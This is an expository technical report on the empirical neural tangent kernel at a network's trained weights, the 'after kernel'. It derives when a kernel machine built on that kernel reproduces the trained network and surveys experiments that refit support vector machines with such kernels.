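# The after kernel and the linearisation of a neural network at its trained parameters

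## Gradient features, kernels and the start and end of training

The after kernel of a neural network is a similarity score for pairs of inputs, computed from the derivatives of the trained network's output with respect to its weights. It is a type of neural tangent kernel, a tool introduced to machine learning in 2018 to describe how very wide networks learn. Most of the theory concerns the kernel at the random weights where training starts, while the after kernel applies the same formula to the weights at the end of training. Researchers study it to see what a network has learned. They also hope that a linear model built on it can reproduce the network's predictions and be used to trace them back to training examples.

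### Gradient features and the empirical kernel

Write f(x; θ) for a network that turns an input x, say an image, into a number by means of a long list of adjustable weights θ. Training starts from random weights θ₀ and a set of n examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ. A loss L measures how far the outputs lie from the labels. The squared loss, for instance, is ½ Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent lowers the loss by many small steps,

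θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where ∇L(θ) lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Theorists often let η shrink towards zero, so that the weights follow a smooth curve, and call the result gradient flow. The weights at the end of training are the final parameters, θ*.

By the chain rule, each example contributes to ∇L the product of its error, f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ, and the gradient of the network's output on that example. This gradient is the gradient feature vector, φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ), where the derivatives are taken with respect to the weights, not the input. It has one entry for each weight, which is the rate at which the output on x would change if that weight changed. A small network with 100,000 weights therefore represents each image by 100,000 numbers.

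The empirical neural tangent kernel (empirical NTK) is the inner product of two such descriptions:

K(x, x') = φ(x) · φ(x').

The kernel's value is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradient vectors. This report follows Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, who call the kernel "empirical" because its value in a finite network depends on the particular weights.

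To see what the number measures, take one gradient step on a single example (x', y') with the squared loss. The weights move by −η (f(x') − y') φ(x'). To first order, the output on some other input x then changes by

−η (f(x') − y') K(x, x').

The output on x' changes by the same expression with K(x', x') in place of K(x, x'), so the ratio K(x, x') / K(x', x') is the share of the change on x' that carries over to x. A ratio near one means the two outputs change by nearly the same amount. If the ratio is zero, a step on x' leaves the output on x unchanged, and if it is negative, the outputs move in opposite directions. The informal note *Neural Tangent Kernel for Explaining NNs* starts from this interpretation and adds that the sensitivity generally shifts over training, since φ depends on θ.

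The kernel values for all pairs of n training examples form an n × n matrix. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, shows that if this matrix stays constant during training, gradient flow shrinks the error along each eigenvector exponentially, at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue. Error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero therefore never shrinks.

### Kernel ridge regression

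A kernel can also serve as the core of a prediction method in its own right. Suppose one fits a linear model w · φ(x) to the labels, with φ held fixed, and picks the w that minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty λ‖w‖². The best w is a combination of the training examples' feature vectors, because any part of w at right angles to all of them would add to the penalty without changing a single fitted value. The features then enter only through their inner products, and the prediction becomes

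f̂(x) = K(x, X) (K(X, X) + λI)⁻¹ y.

Here X is the set of n training inputs, y is their labels, and I is the identity matrix. K(x, X) is the row of n kernel values between x and the training inputs, and K(X, X) is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the training inputs themselves. A larger λ pulls the predictions towards zero. If λ = 0 and K(X, X) is invertible, the method reproduces every training label exactly.

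The vector c = (K(X, X) + λI)⁻¹ y does not involve x, so one can compute it once and write

f̂(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + c₂K(x, x₂) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ).

Every prediction is a weighted sum over training examples, and an example contributes more when its coefficient is large and when x resembles it. Because of the inverse, each coefficient depends on all the inputs and labels, so deleting one example changes the coefficients of the others.

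### The infinite-width theorem

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) named the kernel and studied it in fully connected networks with independent standard normal starting weights, where each layer divides its weighted sum by the square root of the number of neurons that feed it. The paper proved that as the number of neurons in every hidden layer grows without limit, the kernel at the start of training converges to a function that depends on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights, but not on the random draw. For smooth enough activation functions, the kernel in this limit also stays at that function over any finite stretch of training in which the accumulated training signal remains bounded, as it does in least-squares training.

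A network with very wide layers can learn while its kernel stays nearly constant. Each neuron's activation changes by a vanishingly small amount, but there are so many neurons that their combined changes move the output enough to fit the labels.

For the squared loss, when the limiting kernel matrix is invertible, the theorem yields the fully trained network in closed form:

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y + [ f₀(x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X) ].

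The first term is the limit of kernel ridge regression as λ goes to zero. The bracketed term is what remains of the untrained network's random output f₀, and it is zero on the training inputs but generally nonzero elsewhere. So even at infinite width, a single trained network is a kernel machine plus an offset, unless one sets the initial output to zero.

Two experiments measured how much the kernel changes during training at different widths. Jacot and colleagues trained networks of depth four for 200 steps on a toy regression problem. The kernel visibly grew at 500 neurons per layer and hardly changed at 10,000. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 images of handwritten digits and measured the relative change in the kernel. As width increased, the change fell at a rate closer to 1/width, faster than the theoretical upper bound, which is proportional to 1/√width.

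Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, are more sceptical. They simulated 1,000 observations at a time, trained networks 10,000 neurons wide on two thirds of them, and compared test errors over 50 trials. The network with one hidden layer had a mean error of 0.207, against about 0.063 for regression with the kernel derived for it. Adding a second layer cut the network's error by about 7% but left the kernel regression's almost unchanged. The comparison somewhat favours the kernel regression, which is the ideal predictor here because the simulated data came from a Gaussian process with the same one-layer kernel. The equivalence theorem also assumes unlimited training time, while the networks had 3,000 or 6,000 passes through the data. Still, the networks were clearly not equivalent to kernel regression in this experiment, even at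 a width of 10,000.

### Lazy training and feature learning

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the name lazy training to the situation in which a model behaves, from the first step to the last, like its linear approximation around the starting weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + φ₀(x) · (θ − θ₀),

with φ₀ the gradient features at θ₀. What it assumes is that the loss can fall a long way before the gradient features change noticeably. For the squared loss, a sufficient condition is that

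‖f₀ − y‖ × ‖second derivative of f‖ / ‖first derivative of f‖²

be much smaller than one, with both derivatives taken in the weights at θ₀. Now multiply the network's output by a constant α. The second derivative grows by a factor α and the squared first derivative by α², so the ratio falls as 1/α, provided that the starting output is zero and the first factor stays put. Nothing in this argument mentions width or even neural networks. Chizat and colleagues conclude that laziness comes from the scale of the output, and that the 2018 limit is lazy because its scaling makes it so.

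They then deliberately trained practical networks in the lazy regime on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A widened VGG-11, a common image-recognition network, reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. A widened ResNet, a more modern design, fell from 91.0% to 56.7%. Part of the gap is a failure of optimisation, since the lazy VGG-11 classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly, and they cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%. But methods with fixed features, either hand-designed or random, scored 82.3% and 84.2% on the same task, so laziness probably doesn't explain why standard networks do well on it.

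The alternative is feature learning, in which the gradient features, and so the kernel, change during training. This can happen even at infinite width. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a second infinite-width limit, which scales the last layer down by the width instead of by its square root. The weights then have to move further to produce the same output, so the features change. According to the paper, models linearised at the start of training often overestimate how much data a network needs. The paper also cites recent evidence that fine-tuning language models, which means training them further after their initial training, runs close to the linear regime. How lazy a network is therefore depends on both its setup and what it has already learned.

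*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) uses a different definition of "feature", under which features in the lazy regime do evolve with training, contrary to the usual description. This does not conflict with the theorem, which concerns the kernel.

### The after kernel

If the features and the kernel change during training, the kernel at the trained parameters θ* is the one that reflects the finished network's features. Long (2021) introduced the name "after kernel" for the empirical NTK at the end of training in *Properties of the After Kernel*, and credits Fort and colleagues with studying it earlier by training models linearised at various points along a run.

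Three kernels are easy to confuse. The initial kernel is the empirical NTK at the random weights θ₀. It depends on the architecture and the random draw, but not on the labels. The infinite-width kernel is the limit in the theorem of Jacot and colleagues. The architecture determines this kernel, and no network that one could run has it exactly. The after kernel is the empirical NTK of one network at its trained weights θ*, so it depends on the training inputs, the labels, the learning rate and the random seed. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) marks the dependence on training data by writing Kₘ for the after kernel of a network trained on m examples. All three kernels coincide in the lazy limit.

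A network with three weights is enough to show them coming apart. Let f(x) = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where the input has two coordinates. Its gradient features are (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, ax₁, ax₂). Start from a = 0.1, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.1, and the initial kernel is

K(x, x') = 0.01 x₁x₁' + 0.02 x₂x₂'.

By accident of the starting weights, the second coordinate counts twice as much as the first. Now train by gradient flow on the target y = x₁, with inputs whose coordinates are uncorrelated and equally spread. The weights end at a = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and the after kernel is

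K(x, x') = 2 x₁x₁' + x₂x₂'.

The kernel has grown about a hundredfold, and the coordinate that determines the label now has double weight. The growth alone would not affect kernel regression with λ = 0, because a constant factor cancels in the formula. The change in relative weight can affect it, notably when there are too few examples to determine the answer. This change also means that the after kernel already contains information from the labels, which gives a kernel machine built on it an advantage over one built on the initial kernel.

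### Two meanings of attribution

Attributing a prediction to training data means scoring each training example for its part in that prediction. A positive score means that the example raised the output. The term "attribution" covers two different questions, and a method may work well for one and badly for the other.

Decomposition attribution splits a single prediction of a fixed model into terms, one for each training example, that add up to the whole prediction. In kernel regression, the term for example i is cᵢK(x, xᵢ). *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes a version for neural networks that uses the activations feeding the last layer. This version requires a penalty on that layer's weights, and training must have reached a stationary point. Decomposition attribution involves no retraining, and the split is not unique, because a different kernel can give different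 terms with the same total.

Counterfactual attribution estimates how a prediction would have differed had a given example been absent from training. The direct test is leave-one-out retraining, which trains the network again without the example and compares the predictions. Because training is random, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) defines the target as the expected output over that randomness. Retraining separately for every example is infeasible for large models and datasets, so there is interest in estimates that need only the finished network. Influence functions, for example, estimate the effect of giving one example slightly more weight. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces them to robust statistics.

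An example's share in the decomposition can differ greatly from the effect of deleting it. In kernel ridge regression on two identical examples, each with label 1, with every kernel value equal to 1 and λ = 0.01, the prediction at the same point is 2/2.01, or about 0.995, and the decomposition gives each example half of it. Deleting one example lowers the prediction only to 1/1.01, or about 0.990. This drop of about 0.005 is a hundredth of the example's share, because the remaining example gives nearly the same prediction on its own.

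Deleting both examples drops the prediction to zero, although their separate effects sum to just 0.01. This complicates attribution in practice. *TRAK* (2023) observes that the vast majority of methods score a group of examples by adding up its members' scores, and *STRIDE* (2026) identifies the same additive assumption behind both gradient-based and representation-based methods. Duplicates and near-duplicates violate this assumption, and large web datasets contain many of them.

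## What follows mathematically from expanding at the final parameters

### The anchored model and the refitted machine

The theory of lazy training expands the network around its starting weights. The same first-order expansion around the final parameters θ* gives

f̂(x; θ) = f(x; θ*) + φ(x) · (θ − θ*).

From here on, φ(x) means the gradient features at θ*, and K means the after kernel. The expansion is a straight-line function of the weights. It remains as complicated a function of the input as the network itself, because φ(x) comes from the whole network. Multiplying out the bracket gives

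f̂(x; θ) = φ(x) · θ + b(x), where b(x) = f(x; θ*) − φ(x) · θ*.

The first term is a linear model on the gradient features. The second does not depend on θ, so it is a fixed offset with its own value for each input. *TRAK* uses this form to treat a trained binary classifier as a logistic regression, in which each training example has its gradient vector as input and a known offset b(xᵢ).

One can now build two different surrogates. The anchored linear model keeps the offset. The refitted kernel machine discards it and fits w · φ(x) to the labels from scratch, for example with the ridge formula. They are easy to mix up because they share all their features and kernel values, but their kernel forms differ. Suppose K(X, X) is invertible, and move the weights away from θ* by the smallest step that makes the anchored model fit every label. Its predictions are then

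f(x; θ*) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f(X; θ*)),

while the refitted machine with λ = 0 predicts K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y. The anchored model applies the kernel only to the errors that the network left on the training set. If there are none, it returns the network unchanged. The refitted machine has to rebuild the whole function from the labels.

A model with one weight, f(x; w) = w + w²x, shows how far apart the two can be. It has two training examples, both at x = 0, with targets 1 and 3, and training starts from w = 0. The output at x = 0 is w, so the squared loss is ½(w − 1)² + ½(w − 3)², and gradient descent takes w to 2, the mean of the targets. The trained function is 2 + 4x, which gives f(1) = 6.

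This model's single gradient feature is 1 + 2wx. At the start, where w = 0, it equals 1 for every input because the derivative of w² is zero there. The model linearised at the start is therefore constant in x. Fitting it to the data sets that constant to 2, so it predicts 2 at x = 1 and misses the term 4x, which arose entirely during training.

At w = 2 the feature is 1 + 4x, which equals 1 at the training inputs and 5 at x = 1. The refitted machine multiplies this feature by a new coefficient. Fitting the training data gives a coefficient of 2, so the machine predicts 2 × 5 = 10 at x = 1. The anchored model at x = 1 is 6 + 5(w − 2). Its training loss is lowest at w = 2, where the second term is zero, so it predicts 6.

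| Model | Function after fitting | At x = 0 | At x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 2 + 4x | 2 | 6 |
| Linearised at the start | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Refitted after-kernel machine | 2 + 8x | 2 | 10 |
| Anchored linear model | 2 + 4x | 2 | 6 |

The refitted machine overshoots because multiplying the feature by the weight gives w(1 + 2wx) = w + 2w²x, which counts the quadratic term twice. The offset b(x) = −4x corrects this exactly. It is zero at x = 0, where all the training data lie, so the two surrogates fit the training set equally well.

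### Agreement by construction

It is no accident that training the anchored model in this example left it at w = 2. Write the total training loss as Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) and let ℓ'ᵢ be the derivative of the i-th term with respect to the output. The gradient of the loss at θ* is then

Σ ℓ'ᵢ φ(xᵢ).

At θ*, the anchored model has the same outputs as the network, hence the same ℓ'ᵢ, and the same gradient features. The two losses therefore have the same gradient there, even with a weight penalty, which adds the same term to both. So if θ* is a stationary point of the network's loss, it is also a stationary point of the anchored model's loss.

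The usual losses, including squared error and cross-entropy, are convex in the model's output. The anchored model's output is linear in its parameters, so its loss is convex in them too. Every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum, so the final parameters, which are a stationary point, minimise the anchored model's loss. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, identify this step as a core assumption of the linearised Laplace method, which puts error bars on a network's predictions by treating the network as linear around its trained weights.

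The equality f̂(x; θ*) = f(x; θ*) holds on every input for any differentiable network at any weights, including random ones, so it is not evidence that the surrogate is good. θ* can also be a global minimum of the anchored model's loss when the network itself could still improve. For example, the network f(x) = awx has a saddle point where both weights are zero. Both gradient features are zero there, so the anchored model outputs zero whatever its weights, and every choice of weights, including θ*, minimises its loss.

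The minimum also need not be unique. When a network has more weights than training examples and there is no penalty, adding to θ* any vector orthogonal to all the training features leaves every training output unchanged, but may greatly change the outputs on new inputs. Gradient descent on the anchored model stays at θ* if it starts there, but can reach a different minimiser from another starting point. A positive weight penalty makes the minimiser unique.

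An informative test therefore has to move away from θ*. One can refit without the offset, or change the training set and compare the surrogate's new optimum with a network retrained on the changed set.

With early stopping, even the weaker claim that θ* minimises the anchored loss fails. Suppose that training on the example stops at w = 1.5, where the network predicts 1.5 + 2.25 = 3.75 at x = 1 and the gradient feature is 4. The anchored model still has its lowest training loss at w = 2, where it predicts 3.75 + 4 × 0.5 = 5.75 at x = 1. The anchored model at its optimum therefore differs from the early-stopped network it was expanded from. Its prediction here is close to the fully trained network's 6, but the expansion does not guarantee that.

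Practitioners usually stop training when performance on held-out data levels off, and Antorán and colleagues remark that almost nobody trains to convergence. On toy data with a network of 2,600 weights, treating the stopping point as the optimum produced error bars wider than the spread of the targets. Antorán and colleagues fixed this by keeping the features from the stopping point and finding the linear model's own optimum, which is a convex problem and doesn't require retraining the network.

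### An exact formula for homogeneous networks

For one class of networks the refitted machine reproduces the trained network exactly, and here the agreement is not built in. A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L:

f(x; cθ) = c^L f(x; θ).

In this section, L is the degree, not the loss. ReLU activations pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero. Networks that use them have this property if their layers add no constants (bias terms) to their weighted sums. Each layer of weights contributes one factor of c, so L is the number of weight layers.

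Differentiate both sides with respect to c and set c = 1. The result is Euler's identity,

φ(x) · θ* = L f(x; θ*).

The network is thus a linear model on its own gradient features, with coefficients θ*/L and no constant term. The anchored model does have an offset, (1 − L) f(x; θ*), which corrects for its linear term being L times too large at θ*.

Now train with weight decay, which adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. At a stationary point,

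Σ ℓ'ᵢ φ(xᵢ) + λθ* = 0.

The penalty pulls every weight towards zero, and the remaining errors on the training examples supply an equal pull the other way. Solving for θ* and putting the answer into Euler's identity gives

f(x; θ*) = −(1/(Lλ)) Σ ℓ'ᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

The trained network is a weighted sum of after-kernel values, one for each training example. For the squared loss, ℓ'ᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ*) − yᵢ. Solving the resulting equations on the training set turns the formula into

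f(x; θ*) = K(x, X) (K(X, X) + LλI)⁻¹ y,

which is kernel ridge regression with the after kernel and a penalty of Lλ. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, derived this version, and Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, gave the form for general losses. Both papers work with very wide networks, because they want to compute the final kernel without training one. The algebra above does not need the width to be large.

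Omitting the factor L gives the wrong prediction. The earlier example f(x) = awx has degree L = 2. With one training example at x = 1, target 2 and λ = 0.5, training settles where a² = w² = 1.5 and the output is 1.5, apart from the solution with both weights at zero. The after kernel at the training point is w² + a² = 3. Ridge regression with penalty Lλ = 1 also gives 3/(3 + 1) × 2 = 1.5, while using the network's own λ as the penalty would give 3/3.5 × 2, about 1.71.

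The same equivalence holds for any convex loss, because the refitted machine with penalty Lλ has a unique optimum and the coefficients θ*/L satisfy the condition for it. Any advantage that such a network has over regression with its initial kernel therefore comes from its after kernel. On photographs of aeroplanes and cars, Lauditi and colleagues found that kernels adapted to the data gave lower test loss than kernels from the lazy limit, except over a narrow range of small training-set sizes, where feature learning can overfit.

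Lauditi and colleagues also tested the role of weight decay on a two-layer network with 5,000 hidden neurons and 300 images from two classes of CIFAR-10. The kernel formula closely matched the network's test predictions with weight decay, but failed to match them without it. Since the formula follows algebraically from stationarity, the close match mainly confirms that training came near enough to a stationary point. Without weight decay (λ = 0), the formula divides zero by zero, and they explain that the influence of the random starting weights then never dies out. The final kernel alone cannot determine such a network's output, which in general depends on the kernel throughout training (the path kernel).

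Other experiments have found that regression with the after kernel comes close to the trained network in the feature-learning regime, and Lauditi and colleagues note that there is no complete theory of when this happens. The identity gives a sufficient condition. It is also not specific to lazy training. Bordelon and Pehlevan point out that in the lazy limit, weight decay towards zero eventually shrinks both the kernel and the output to zero, whereas a network that learns features can settle at a nonzero solution.

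As an attribution, the formula splits a prediction exactly, with −ℓ'ᵢK(x, xᵢ)/(Lλ) as the share of example i. But the split is not the only exact one. The output of a bias-free ReLU network is homogeneous of degree 1 in the weights of each layer taken separately. Repeating the derivation for a single layer gives

f(x; θ*) = −(1/λ) Σ ℓ'ᵢ Kₗ(x, xᵢ),

where Kₗ is the part of the after kernel that comes from layer l. Each layer's part therefore reproduces the whole network by itself. For the last layer this part is the conjugate kernel, the inner product of the activations in the last hidden layer, which is much cheaper to compute. The totals agree for every layer while the shares of individual examples can differ. Removing an example from training would change the kernel as well as the coefficients, so none of these shares measures the effect of a deletion.

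### Cross-entropy and several outputs

Nothing in the derivation depends on the squared loss, but the coefficients look different for classification. In a two-class problem with labels +1 and −1, the network's output is a logit, a score that the logistic function turns into a probability. If pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class of example i, then ℓ'ᵢ = −yᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and

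f(x; θ*) = (1/(Lλ)) Σ yᵢ (1 − pᵢ) K(x, xᵢ).

An example whose correct class the network gives probability 0.6 has a coefficient forty times that of an example at 0.99. The solution no longer has a closed form in the labels, because the pᵢ depend on the outputs being solved for. Refitting the machine therefore requires numerical optimisation, though the problem is still convex.

With C classes the network has C logits, and each logit has its own gradient. The kernel between two inputs becomes a C × C table, whose entry for classes k and m is the inner product of the gradient of logit k on one input with the gradient of logit m on the other. The scalar ℓ'ᵢ becomes a vector, the predicted probabilities minus the target probabilities, and

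f_k(x; θ*) = −(1/(Lλ)) Σᵢ Σₘ K_km(x, xᵢ) (pᵢₘ − yᵢₘ).

For 50,000 training images in ten classes, the full kernel matrix has 500,000 rows and 250 billion entries.

The expansion has to be in the logits. Probabilities come out of the softmax function, which exponentiates the logits and normalises them to sum to one, and this destroys homogeneity. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, make the same choice in their study of lazy training, where they count the softmax as part of the loss. This keeps the kernel of the logits nearly constant in wide networks, which it would not be for the softmax outputs. They penalise the distance from the starting weights, with strength β, and obtain

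f(x) = f₀(x) − (1/β) Σ K₀(x, xᵢ)(pᵢ − yᵢ),

where K₀ is now the initial kernel. The structure is the same as at the final parameters, with two differences. The starting output f₀ remains as an offset, because the penalty pulls towards θ₀ and not towards zero. And there is no factor L, because the linearised model has degree 1 in the displacement from θ₀.

*TRAK* avoids the C × C tables by using a single output for each example, f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. The cross-entropy loss −log p equals log(1 + exp(−f)), so a problem with any number of classes becomes one logistic regression. The loss is convex in f, and the argument about the anchored model applies in full. The homogeneous formula does not carry over in the same way, because with more than two classes f involves the logarithm of a sum of exponentials over the wrong classes, and doubling all the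 logits does not double f. Computing f also requires the correct label, even for test examples.

### The max-margin limit without weight decay

Classifiers trained without weight decay need separate treatment because their loss has no stationary point once the network classifies every training example correctly. If the network is homogeneous, scaling up the weights raises the predicted probability of every correct label and lowers the cross-entropy further. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction can converge.

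Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, worked out where the direction goes. They assume a homogeneous network, a loss with an exponential tail such as the logistic loss, and a moment in training at which the total loss falls below a threshold that guarantees perfect training accuracy (ln 2 for the logistic loss). From then on the loss tends to zero and the norm of the weights to infinity. The direction θ/‖θ‖ approaches limit points, and each limit point lies along a solution of the first-order optimality conditions for the problem

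minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every i.

This is the same as maximising the normalised margin, which is the smallest value of yᵢ f(xᵢ) over the training set after scaling the weights to length one.

The link to the after kernel takes only a few lines. Let θ* now denote a solution of those conditions, with φ and K evaluated there. The conditions require that

θ* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ φ(xᵢ),

with αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 unless example i sits exactly on the margin, where yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ*) = 1. Set w = θ*/L. By Euler's identity w · φ(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ; θ*), so w satisfies yᵢ w · φ(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example, again with equality wherever αᵢ is positive. These are precisely the optimality conditions of a hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), the linear classifier with the smallest ‖w‖ that keeps every training example on the correct side with a margin of at least 1. Fitting a hard-margin SVM is a convex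 problem, so the conditions suffice. The network therefore equals that SVM on the after kernel:

f(x; θ*) = (1/L) Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

Only examples on the margin contribute. The growing norm of the actual weights only rescales the whole kernel, so it doesn't change the SVM's classifications. There is no constant term. Long cites this theory as part of the reason for judging after kernels by refitting a hard-margin SVM.

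The equivalence holds the features fixed, so the SVM solution is globally optimal only for the kernel at θ*. The network's own margin problem is not convex, and Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases where gradient descent ends with a margin below the best possible. A different network with different features might separate the data by a larger margin. The theorem is also stated for limit points because the direction of the parameters need not converge. Lyu and Li construct a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever. In such a case, each limit point has its own kernel and SVM.

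For gradient descent with discrete steps, the proof assumes a smooth network, which excludes ReLU. For ReLU networks, it covers only gradient flow, and the kernel uses a particular choice of gradient where the derivative does not exist. With more than two classes, the margin becomes the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit, and the results still hold with a correspondingly modified optimisation problem.

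### Biases, normalisation and unfinished training

Few commonly used networks satisfy all these conditions. Biases are the mildest violation. A bias in the first layer is harmless because it scales together with the weights beside it. Later biases pass through fewer layers of weights, so they contribute terms of lower degree. In a two-layer ReLU network with output bias d, Euler's identity becomes φ(x) · θ* = 2f(x; θ*) − d, so the kernel sum falls short of the network's output by d/2 on every input. The model w + w²x from the start of this section fails in the same way because it mixes terms of degree 1 and degree 2. Lyu and Li leave extending their theorem to biases as an open problem, although the normalised margin also rose during training in a network with biases.

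Normalisation layers cause a more serious problem. They rescale activations to a standard size, so multiplying the weights before them by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged. Antorán and colleagues show that the loss of such a network has no local minimum once a weight penalty is added, because shrinking those weights always lowers the penalty without changing the fit. Strictly speaking, the stationary point that the kernel formula requires therefore never exists for these networks. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) plots a case where training ends at a point that optimises neither the penalised network loss nor the linearised one.

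The after kernel also becomes partly arbitrary. Scaling the normalised weights by k divides their gradient features by k and their part of the kernel by k². The parts from other weights stay the same. Two networks that agree on every input can therefore have after kernels that weight the layers differently, and refitting can give different predictions. Antorán and colleagues make the error bars of the linearised Laplace method unique again by giving each normalised group of weights its own penalty and choosing its strength from the data.

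The refitted machine may still be able to represent the network when homogeneity fails. If the last layer is linear, the activations that feed it are the derivatives of the output with respect to that layer's weights, so they are among the gradient features. The network is then a linear combination of its gradient features, whatever the earlier layers look like. But fitting to the labels is no longer guaranteed to find that combination. The formula for the last layer alone holds more widely because its conditions concern only that layer's weights. It still applies when earlier layers have biases or normalisation, and a bias on the output only adds a constant.

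Unfinished training leaves an error that one can write down. Let r = Σ ℓ'ᵢ φ(xᵢ) + λθ be the gradient that remains when training stops. For a homogeneous network, repeating the derivation with r in place of zero gives

f(x; θ) = −(1/(Lλ)) Σ ℓ'ᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + (1/(Lλ)) φ(x) · r,

with features and kernel at the stopping point. With ten layers and λ = 0.0005, the factor 1/(Lλ) is 200, so even a small leftover gradient can matter. Weak weight decay makes the formula more fragile.

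Weak decay also makes it slower to become true. Under gradient flow the output changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σ ℓ'ᵢ K(x, xᵢ) − Lλ f(x),

where K is the kernel at the current moment. Contributions from earlier in training fade at the rate Lλ, and the kernel at the end accounts for the output only once the contributions from older kernels have died away. At a learning rate of 0.1 and the values above, that takes several times 2,000 steps, counted from when the kernel stops changing.

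The max-margin limit takes much longer to reach. The norm of the weights grows only like the L-th root of the logarithm of training time, so in a three-layer network, increasing the training time from a thousand units to a million raises the norm by roughly a quarter. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits for 10,000 passes through the data. At a constant learning rate, the normalised margin reached about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, so the first network was evidently far from its limit. Their theory also shows that training reaches points that approximately satisfy the optimality conditions in finite time, but an ordinary training run may well end before the approximation is accurate.

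## Refitting experiments with the after kernel

A kernel machine refitted with a trained network's after kernel reproduces the network exactly only under conditions that ordinary training rarely meets, so experiments are needed to measure how close it comes in practice. They usually compare the machine's test error with the test errors of the network and of a kernel machine that uses the initial kernel.

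### How quickly the kernel improves

Long ran this experiment on three two-class problems. Two used handwritten digits from MNIST (3 against 8 and 5 against 6), and the third used cats against dogs from CIFAR-10. One type of network was a small version of VGG, a convolutional design that slides small filters across the image. The other was fully connected, with four hidden layers of 94 neurons. Both had about 100,000 weights, and versions with 60,000 had nearly the same test error. Every result is an average over ten runs with different starting weights.

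Long extracted the kernel after 0, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and fitted a hard-margin SVM with each. This type of SVM has no penalty strength to tune, so no kernel could gain an advantage from a luckier choice of penalty.

Long published the error rates only as plots, which show that the after kernel gave a much lower test error than the initial kernel for the fully connected networks on both digit problems and for the convolutional network on cats and dogs. The convolutional network's initial kernel was already good for digits, and training improved it slightly at most. Where the gain was large, most of it came within a few epochs, as Fort and colleagues had found under similar conditions.

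For much of training, the SVM was also far more accurate than the network that supplied its kernel, and the network caught up only later. Long interprets this to mean that the kernel forms early, and the rest of training mostly fits a linear model to the resulting features. But part of the early gap arises simply because the SVM is trained to its optimum on whatever features it receives, while a network after three epochs has barely begun to fit the data.

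### What the trained kernel responds to

To find out what the gradient features had captured, Long altered the test images and measured the cosine similarity between the features of each original image and those of its altered version. The similarity is 1 if the two feature vectors point in the same direction.

One alteration swaps the top left quarter of an image with the bottom right quarter. This preserves strokes and textures but changes the overall arrangement, so a kernel that depends on the arrangement should give the original and altered images a low similarity. For the convolutional networks, the similarity fell during training, most of all on cats and dogs. For the fully connected networks, it jumped after one epoch and then declined slowly, but stayed above its starting level.

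Long suggests that the random starting features of a fully connected network work like a hash, so that any large change to the image produces unrelated features. If so, a low similarity can mean either sensitivity to the arrangement or no useful structure, and interpreting the swap test also requires the error rates.

The other alterations were a one-pixel shift, a small rotation (a quarter of a radian, or about 14 degrees) and a slight zoom. For these, the similarity rose sharply after one epoch and then declined, usually settling above its initial value. An exception was the convolutional network on cats and dogs, whose kernel ended up much less stable under rotation than at the start.

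Adding randomly shifted and rotated images to the training data generally did not make the kernel more stable, although it lowered the test error of both the networks and the SVMs. These findings are compatible because a classifier's coefficients can cancel the changes that a shift causes in its features, leaving its output the same.

### The conjugate kernel and the learning rate

Long also compared the after kernel with the conjugate kernel, which is the part of the after kernel that comes from the last layer. For the convolutional networks trained on digits, the two kernels had similar values throughout training. For the fully connected networks, and for the convolutional network trained on cats and dogs, the values were similar at the start but much less similar afterwards.

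Even so, SVMs built on the two kernels were about equally accurate in most cases. The clearest exception was the convolutional network on 5 against 6, where the SVM with the full after kernel was substantially more accurate. Similar test errors are therefore weak evidence that two kernels agree or that they would give the same attributions.

Long also varied the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 on digits and from 0.01 to 0.04 on cats and dogs, stopping each network once its training loss fell to 0.01. Larger learning rates generally gave kernels with lower SVM test error and lower similarity under the quadrant swap. These results fit Long's hypothesis that large steps help networks generalise partly because they take training further from the lazy regime.

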